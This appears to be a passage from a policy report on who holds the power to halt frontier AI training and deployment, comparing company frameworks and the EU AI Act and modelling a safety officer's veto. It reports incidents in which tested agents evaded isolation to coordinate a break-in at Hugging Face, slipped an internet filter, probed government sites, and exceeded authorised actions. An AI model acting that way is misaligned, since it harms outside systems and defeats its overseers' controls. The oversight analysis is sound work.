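Outside reviewers have even less power. Anthropic must hire at least one when a report on a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could dramatically speed up AI research) omits information that an outside expert would need. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. The reviewers see an almost complete report and may publish their disagreements. But they receive it only around the time that the board and the Trust do, and then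 have 30 days to comment, so their criticism will often arrive after the executives have decided.

Finally, the board can change the rules if the chief executive and the officer propose the change and the board consults the Trust first. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

### The powers compared

Three other large developers described their procedures in 2025, and later versions may differ. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a corporate governance body to approve the general release of a model above a danger threshold, but doesn't say whether anyone can overrule that body. In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a leadership team reviews the evidence and either approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, but names nobody with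 the right to stop a release.

| Who may halt | Kind of power | What it covers | After a halt | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt right, plus an approval right on unpublished terms | Releases; unclear for training and internal use | The release waits until the company deals with the concerns | Not public |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Releases, major internal agents, and development of Critical models | Leadership decides what to do | OpenAI's leadership |
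| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approval, jointly with the chief executive | Development and deployment | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Approval requirement | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Approval requirement | General release of models above a threshold | No general release until the body is satisfied | Not stated |
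| Meta's leadership team | Management's own decision | Release, and development at the highest level of risk | More tests or safeguards | Not stated |
| xAI | No named holder | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A Google DeepMind release has to wait for approval, but this is a weaker check than it may look in the table if the people on the governance body also run the company, because their approval is then just another management decision. OpenAI's committee has the advantage of answering to a separate organisation that appoints the company's directors, even though most of the same people sit on both boards.

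### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this promise.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

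Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay only under certain conditions. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt just as cheaply, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

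These conditions do not cover the case that worried Anthropic, in which its competitors are close behind and careless. In that case, the company may pause but is not required to. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one company may do little good if its rivals catch up within months. However, every company in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. Each may be right about the effect of its own pause, even though all would prefer that everyone wait.

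The policy rewrite changed the conditions under which Anthropic had promised to pause more than it changed who could make the company pause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company could also revise the policy, so the old promise never gave outsiders the right to enforce a pause.

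In one respect, the new policy gives others more power. If Anthropic went ahead with a dangerous model because its competitors were doing the same, marginal risk would probably play a major role in its reasoning, so the board and the Trust would both have to approve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. Two bodies outside management may therefore now have a veto in the case that the old pledge covered and the new promises don't. Whether this restrains the company as well as the pledge did depends on whether the directors and trustees would ever refuse.

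### An incident before any release

The most serious incident of 2026 happened during testing, before OpenAI had a release that anyone could block. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models were being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

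OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the test. On June 27, people responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to halt it. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. So at least in June, staff dealing with a technical problem seem to have made the decision to continue. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier trouble. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

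A committee that can veto only the release of a finished model can prevent customers from misusing it. But by then the company may have trained and tested the model for months, and if the model's own behaviour is dangerous, some of the harm can happen during that time.

### Who decided on the pauses?

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its coming model, Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had slowed down to strengthen its safeguards. It had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it had also put its largest frontier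 training run on hold. The company made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although this requires about 20% more computing power.

OpenAI used "we" when it announced the pause, which could mean that an executive acted alone, that managers accepted advice from the Safety Advisory Group, or that the company paused because it expected its committee to object. Management may also have just followed its own rule, since the framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

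OpenAI didn't follow all of its rules. It had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still unfinished on August 18. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and classified Astra as Critical at the start of September, and Not For Private Gain complains that it did so without finishing the update. The public doesn't know whether the committee considered insisting on the new rules first.

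OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both reports describe the pause as a decision by the company.

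The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This case looks most like a block, because it concerned a release and followed from test results. But a company can also withdraw a release because it agrees with the tests, fears a lawsuit or expects its committee to refuse. In the last case, the committee's veto would have affected the decision without being used, as presidents' vetoes often do. The reports don't show which happened, so the shelved release isn't evidence that the committee used its veto.

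Anthropic also had trouble with its evaluations. It accidentally left its models connected to the internet, and they gained access to other organisations' systems. On August 31, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have proposed or approved these steps. But under the policy, the officer and the chief executive decide together, so even the officer's signature wouldn't show that one had overruled the other.

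These pauses show that managers will sometimes stop valuable work without being publicly ordered to, but they came after something had gone wrong or tests had produced alarming results. A right to block is most useful when management sees the same evidence as the veto holder and still wants to go ahead, and none of the published accounts describes such a disagreement.

### Evaluators and auditors who can only report

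In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things that a reviewer of finished reports would miss, such as a test that staff repeated until the model passed. As reported so far, the pledges promise these evaluators access to training runs but not the right to stop them. Their reports could still make existing vetoes more useful. OpenAI's committee, for example, could learn about a problem from someone other than the managers who want to release the model.

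On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit (2026) describes it as legally unenforceable, so an auditor who finds a serious problem can't use it to force a company to stop. A board committee that only receives the auditor's report would be another adviser. It could become more powerful than the auditor only if its company gives it the right to refuse a release.

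### The European Commission can restrict sales

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that doesn't depend on a company's consent. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

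The European Commission's power is a halt right, because companies don't need its consent before they release a model. The power applies only within the EU. A company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere or using it for its own research.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it usually knows less about the model than the company that built it. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a dangerous model. As at OpenAI, the experts advise and a less-informed body holds the power to block. The main difference from OpenAI's committee is that the Commission is independent, since none of its members helps to run the company.

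### How many can really block?

A true right to block lets someone outside management stop a project that management wants to continue. The documents clearly establish three such rights. OpenAI's committee can halt a release. Anthropic's board and Trust can each refuse to approve a Risk Report, but only when marginal risk plays a major role in the report. The European Commission can take a model off the European market.

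Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Google DeepMind's governance bodies might also have vetoes. The officer has one if the chief executive can't proceed without the officer's agreement, and the governance bodies have one if management can't overrule them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's outside reviewers, the embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors can only advise or report.

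Of the three clear rights, only Anthropic's covers a model still in development. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, and whether its committee could have stopped that test depends on a contract OpenAI hasn't published.

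## How should a power to halt model deployment be designed?

A launch that the company would not make without review should require the safety officer's consent. Other launches can go ahead unless she objects. If she blocks a launch, the company should usually still be able to release the model more narrowly. Her power should start before the company uses the model internally, and only the board should be able to override her. The hardest part is making the power last, because whoever grants it can often take it back.

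### Whose interests should the veto serve?

In the launch example, a launch is worth 1 to the board, an accident costs it 20, and the probability of an accident, *q*, is equally likely to be anything up to 0.08. The cautious officer, with her limit of 0.04, raises the board's average payoff from 0.20 to 0.30. (Figures for the officer, the board, management and the public are again original calculations.)

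If an accident also harms people outside the company, bringing the public's total loss to 40, the public would want a launch only when *q* is below 0.025.

| The officer blocks when *q* is above | Board's average payoff | Public's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.025 (the public's own limit) | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 (the board's own limit) | 0.31 | 0.00 |
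| 0.08 (she never blocks) | 0.20 | −0.60 |

Whether an officer is too cautious depends on whom she is supposed to serve. An officer who blocks everything above 0.02 is no use to the board but close to ideal for the public.

Whether the expert needs a formal veto also depends on whom she serves. If she serves whoever makes the deployment decision, her advice is often enough, but a board may need her to have a veto to restrain managers who are eager to deploy. If she serves the public, a veto that the board designs for its own purposes may be too weak, and the law may have to give the power to someone else, who will usually know less about the model.

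### What should happen when the officer is late?

Suppose the officer reviews only a random half of the launches in time. The unreviewed launches go ahead if the officer has a right to halt, but wait if the officer's approval is required. A launch that waits is worth 0 to the board.

| Highest possible *q* | Average value of an unreviewed launch | Board's payoff with a halt right | Board's payoff with an approval requirement |
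|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.44 | 0.06 |

If *r* is the share of launches she reviews in time and *U* is what a launch is worth to the board, the halt right is better by

(1 − *r*) × E[*U*].

However strict the officer is, the halt right is better under this formula if the board would launch without any officer, and the approval requirement is better if it wouldn't. A company could therefore use a halt right for small updates and an approval requirement for a model much more capable than its predecessor.

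The calculation somewhat understates the value of the approval requirement, because it treats a delayed launch as lost. If the officer reviews the launch later instead, the approval requirement is better even when *q* is at most 0.08, as long as the delay reduces the launch's value to the board by less than a third.

Management may also influence which launches she gets to review. If it launches the riskier half before she can review them, a halt right brings the board only 0.20, the same as having no officer, while an approval requirement brings 0.30. When launches must wait for her, management has a reason to send her the evidence early and to pay for enough staff to read it. But she can then block a launch by doing nothing, without having to explain why.

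### What should be left after a block?

In deciding how widely to release a model, a narrow release is usually a better default than no release. With an officer whose bias is 0.1, the best such default, 0.26, cuts the board's average loss from 0.044 to 0.026. The default doesn't have to be exact, since even a very narrow release of 0.1 achieves more than half of that improvement, lowering the loss to 0.033.

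This advice fails if too many models are unsafe for anyone to use. If the right decision is 0 for some models and is spread evenly over the scale for the rest, as before, a default of 0.26 is worse than no release once the first group exceeds about 21% of models. The squared loss also counts a narrow release of a dangerous model as a small mistake. That is reasonable if the harm grows with the number of customers, but not if a single customer could use the model to make a weapon.

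A restricted default also has to be technically possible. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A company that wants a narrow release as its default should build and test its access controls before it needs them.

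The board can also require management to submit several release plans for the officer to choose from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes deployment decisions as covering whether, how and under what conditions a company releases a system. The table shows the benefit of extra plans when the officer's bias is 0.1 and she can always choose no release.

| Releases the officer may approve | Board's average loss | Share of the gain from the best delegation |
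|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.044 | 53% |
| 0.39 or 0.78 | 0.021 | 83% |
| 0.28, 0.55 or 0.83 | 0.015 | 91% |
| Anything from 0 up | 0.009 | 99% |

A second plan halves the loss, and a third helps much less. The board should choose the stages itself, since management may have little reason to offer a narrow stage.

The calculation leaves out what the company could learn from an early stage, which is another reason to release in stages. However, it also assumes that a narrow release stays narrow. If the company gives customers a copy of the model to run themselves, it may not be able to stop them from passing it on.

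### How long should a halt last?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a system of halts for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by asking one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked might then have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say.

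The launch example supports this kind of escalation. Suppose a day's halt lowers the board's payoff by 0.01. Since an accident lowers it by 20, the halt is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing one. A longer halt that lowers the payoff by 0.1 needs more than a 1 in 200 chance, and cancelling a launch, which gives up its full value of 1, needs more than a 1 in 20 chance. It therefore makes sense to let a junior engineer stop work for a day on weak evidence, but to require better evidence before the halt continues.

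Most short halts will then be false alarms, which doesn't show that staff are abusing the power. Someone still could, and Hastings-Woodhouse considers the danger that a saboteur might pretend to be worried about safety. One answer is to let staff only request a halt, but a request might take too long if the danger is immediate. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to let anyone start a halt and to require senior approval after an hour. Repeated halts would need a similar check, because a hundred one-day halts do as much harm as one cancelled launch.

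Toyota gives everyone on its production lines a comparable power by letting them pull a cord that stops the line. But Perez points out that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the leak the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Delaying a new model is more like not opening a plant, but withdrawing a model that hospitals or software companies already rely on may require a planned sequence.

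A halt also needs a rule for what happens when it expires. Grenadier and colleagues found that when an expert prefers to act late, the best rule lets her choose any launch date up to a cut-off. This supports a time limit, but in their model every project is eventually worth launching, whereas some AI models may never be safe to release. When the time limit is reached, the board should therefore decide whether to extend the halt, and the AI model should not launch automatically.

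A deadline for the review can do harm. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a superior who can investigate a proposed product before approving it. The longer she investigates, the more likely she is to find out whether it suits her, but the less time is left before a rival product replaces it. She investigates less when the product will soon be replaced, and if time is short enough, she approves it without investigating.

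They add that a subordinate whose project doesn't suit his superior might submit it late for this reason, though she could then treat lateness as a warning. If the officer's review period starts when she has received the complete test results, management can't shorten it by sending them late.

### Which decisions should the veto cover?

A veto over releases can become useless if much of the danger comes earlier. Suppose half of the accident risk in the launch example arises while the company is training the model and using it internally. When the officer rules on the release, she can only prevent the remaining risk of *q*/2, so she allows any launch with *q* below 0.08. In this example that is every launch, and the board gets 0.20, the same as without an officer. If she could stop the project before the risk began, she would do so whenever *q* was above 0.04, and the board would get 0.30.

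She hasn't become careless. Once the earlier risk is in the past, the board too would want to release every model in the example.

The calculation assumes that the officer knows *q* before training begins, but she would know much less at that point. Several checkpoints are therefore better than one early decision. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four: before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, which gives a minority a veto. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, four members of a nine-member board could stop the project.

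Internal use needs separate attention because outsiders can't see it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public scrutiny of a released model often reveals problems and the company responds. A model that only employees use gets no such scrutiny. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that each AI company create an oversight board for internal use, alongside a team to supervise that use day to day. The board could require background checks before staff get access to a model. It would have a veto if the company needed the board's consent to start using a model internally.

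Outsiders would also need to know how such arrangements work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend that developers disclose how they govern internally deployed models, as well as the models' capabilities, uses and safeguards. Developers could include some of this information in the private reports that new laws in California, New York and the EU require.

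The right to stop a model after its release is useful only if someone is able to stop it. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of these. Perez judged that a stop had been possible in principle in 632 of those cases, but that legal authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in the other 126. But for systems that acted with little supervision, such as robots and self-driving cars, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

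The first result depends heavily on Perez's convention of treating deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The second rests on few cases and on ratings of autonomy that often differed between the two language models. The database also records failures, so it misses many successful stops. Still, the results suggest that a written right to halt an AI agent may be of little use unless the company has also built and tested a way to halt it. Perez recommends a legal duty to maintain this capacity wherever an agent can be stopped.

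### Who decides what the officer sees?

An officer can block only the models she reviews. If management sends her the safer ones and finds reasons to exempt the others, her judgement won't help much. The bank study showed that people change figures to get past a cut-off, so the team that wants to release a model should not also run the tests that decide whether she reviews it.

The company can also send her some randomly chosen exempt models to check. Suppose management can avoid a block by adjusting a test score. It gains a launch worth 1 if nobody notices, but if the adjustment is discovered, it loses the launch and suffers a penalty worth 3, such as delays to its next releases. If a check always uncovers the adjustment, checking a quarter of the exempt models is enough to remove the incentive to adjust scores. If a check uncovers it only half the time, the company has to check half of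 them.

The officer also needs her own access to the evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can give his superior information that helps her investigate. If their aims are far apart, he withholds it, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. He shares it more readily if she can't overrule him. Giving the officer a veto may therefore make management less willing to share information with her. Unless she has a right to see every test run, she could lose some of the knowledge that makes the veto useful.

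Internal auditors could check whether the expert who holds the veto sees everything. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that auditors would also help companies meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to assign responsibility for the largest risks. Few companies seem to have internal auditors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. These scores measure what companies had written down by the end of 2025, so some companies may have had checks they didn't describe.

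Employees who disagree with a decision may know things that the officer and the auditors don't. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. The panel's members should ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command. An employee can have someone else present the objection if they fear retaliation, and can appeal if the panel rejects it.

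### Formal and real authority

The right to decide doesn't guarantee control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control *real authority*. In their model, a principal and an agent each try to learn which of several projects is best. If the principal succeeds, she chooses her favourite. If she fails and the agent succeeds, she approves his recommendation, because picking a project blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority even though she could legally refuse.

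A committee that can halt a release but has little time to study the model risks approving whatever management recommends. Meanwhile, an officer with no formal power may have a large influence because nobody else understands the tests.

A veto holder who knows little can still use the veto to get information. Aghion and Tirole note that if one possible project would do real harm and the agent can prove which one, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent rules that project out. This is a good argument for requiring a safety case, but it holds only if the evidence can settle whether a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

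Real authority also affects how hard people work. Let *E* be the probability that the principal learns enough to overrule the agent, and *b* what he gains if his favourite project goes ahead. His effort, *e*, satisfies

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*),

where *g*′(*e*) is the cost of a little more effort. The more often he expects her to overrule him, the less he tries to find out.

Overrides can also lead the safety officer to stop studying the tests. Learning *q* is worth 0.25 to her if her blocks always stand, but only 0.25(1 − *E*) if a higher authority overrides a share *E* of them regardless of *q*. If the effort of studying the tests lowers her payoff by 0.15, she stops once *E* exceeds 40%.

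As with gatekeeping, the company should discourage overrides without banning them. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement called *contingent delegation*, in which the agent can start a project without permission and the principal can stop it later at some loss to herself. The principal stops it only when a lot is at stake, so the agent keeps more of his incentive to investigate than if he needed approval first. To override the officer, the board might similarly have to vote openly and send its written reasons to a regulator.

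### Can a company promise not to overrule its officer?

A company's internal rules can give the officer a veto, but whoever made the rules can usually change them. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that formal authority inside an organisation always stays at the top, because the boss can overturn any subordinate's decision. The boss can still delegate informally by making a promise that it is in her interest to keep.

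Suppose that if the board overrides the officer once, she stops studying the tests, and the board loses the benefit of her work on every later launch. It keeps its promise if

*D* ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × *V*.

Here *D* is what the board gains from the override, *V* is the value of her veto to the board on each later launch, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the board values the next launch relative to the present one.

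In the launch example, *V* is 0.10. As with advice, a board that knows only that she objects to a launch prefers to hold it. The board is tempted to override her when it learns more, perhaps from her own report. If *q* is just above 0.04, the launch is worth almost 0.20 to the board, which still respects her veto if δ is at least 2/3.

The board's promise to honour a block is weakest for the most important launches. If δ is 0.9, the board will honour a block as long as *D* is at most 0.90. *D* can exceed this limit if every gain and loss from a launch, including the cost of an accident, is more than 4.5 times as large as usual. The board will also care less about later launches if it expects a competitor to take over the market before they happen.

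Management is even less likely to keep such a promise. The eager management, which would launch whenever *q* is below 0.07, gets 0.43 on average with no officer and 0.36 with her, so it gains nothing by preserving her veto. It might honour the veto if doing so reassured customers or regulators, but with δ at 0.9, this reassurance would have to be worth about 0.12 per launch.

| Source of the veto | Who can take it back | What keeps it in force | When it is likely to fail |
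|---|---|---|---|
| Management's promise | Management | Management's own gain from honouring it | Management is eager and outsiders don't reward restraint |
| A rule made by the board | The board | The value of the officer's future work to the board | One launch matters far more than the rest |
| Law | Usually the legislature | Penalties or court orders | The law covers the wrong decisions, or breaking it pays |

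A board-level veto therefore helps only when the problem is management rather than the board. A law can bind both, and it doesn't depend on whether they value the officer's work, because it still applies after they have broken it. An expected penalty of 0.43 per override would be enough to deter the eager management in this example.

A good law on halting deployment is hard to write. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully specified when a system could restart.

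The June order to Anthropic shows what can happen without such rules. The government relied on export controls and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed that the weakness in its safeguards justified the order. Access returned in stages by July 1, after the company trained a filter that blocked the method of attack. A law could specify in advance what evidence justifies a halt and what the company must show to end it.

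### Objections to a safety veto

Officers may become too cautious if people blame them for accidents but not for blocking useful products. As the launch example showed, this matters most when the company would have made good launches without an officer. But if *q* can be as high as 0.2, the board would launch nothing without an officer, so even an officer who blocks every launch with *q* above 0.02 raises the board's payoff from 0 to 0.08.

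Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want researchers and affected communities to have vetoes over military uses of AI. They suggest safeguards that would also suit a safety officer's veto. Veto holders could act only for reasons defined in advance and would decide as a group, and others could appeal their decisions.

However, defining the reasons in advance limits the officer's use of her judgement, which the board needs because it can't always verify whether a danger threshold has been crossed. If it could, it could write an automatic rule instead. The rules can limit her to halting deployment over certain kinds of harm, such as help with making weapons, but they should leave her some freedom to judge the evidence.

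Fear of blame can also push an officer towards approval, since management may punish her for blocking a launch long before any accident happens. Sahoo and colleagues therefore want to protect veto holders from retaliation. The company could give its officer a fixed term and let only the board dismiss her. It could also ask her to record her risk estimate each time she approves or blocks a launch. The board could compare these estimates with later test results and minor incidents, which are more common than serious accidents.

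Giving one officer a veto may also lead everyone else to stop feeling responsible. Managers may send her a model they have doubts about and assume that she will catch any problem. Garfagnini and colleagues found a similar effect when two people must both agree to a project. Sahoo and colleagues have the opposite concern, that nobody is responsible when responsibility is spread over many people. Their model assumes that adding a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable, but they don't show this.

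The company can reduce the problem by holding managers responsible for what they propose, even after the officer has approved it. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of who has real authority. Under that view, an officer who saw only a summary of the tests would bear less blame than the managers who wrote the summary.

The final objection is that a competitor may release an equally dangerous model anyway. Suppose this happens half the time when the company blocks a model. A block then prevents only half of the expected harm, but if the competitor's model is equally useful, the public also loses only half of the benefit. The public's limit on *q* therefore stays at 0.025, and the block is still right, although it does half as much good.

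The objection is stronger when the company would use a launch to do good in ways its competitor wouldn't, for example by paying for safety research. If the competitor's launch would replace half of the harm but none of the benefit, the public's limit rises to 0.05. An officer with a limit of 0.04 would then be slightly too strict for the public, whereas before she was too lax. The company itself has less of an excuse, because its competitor's launch doesn't reduce the damage the company would suffer from its own accidents.

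Sahoo and colleagues model the pressure from competitors with a scale of restraint from 0 to 1. With the numbers they choose, organisations that restrain themselves voluntarily settle at 0.15. In their model, a veto raises restraint to whatever level the rule sets. This depends on their assumption that the rule binds every organisation, so one company's veto wouldn't have the same effect.

A law that covers all developers in a country would come closer. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a similar advantage in a single government project, which could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. The project would still face rivals abroad, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that when tests are inconclusive, it might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of losing to them.
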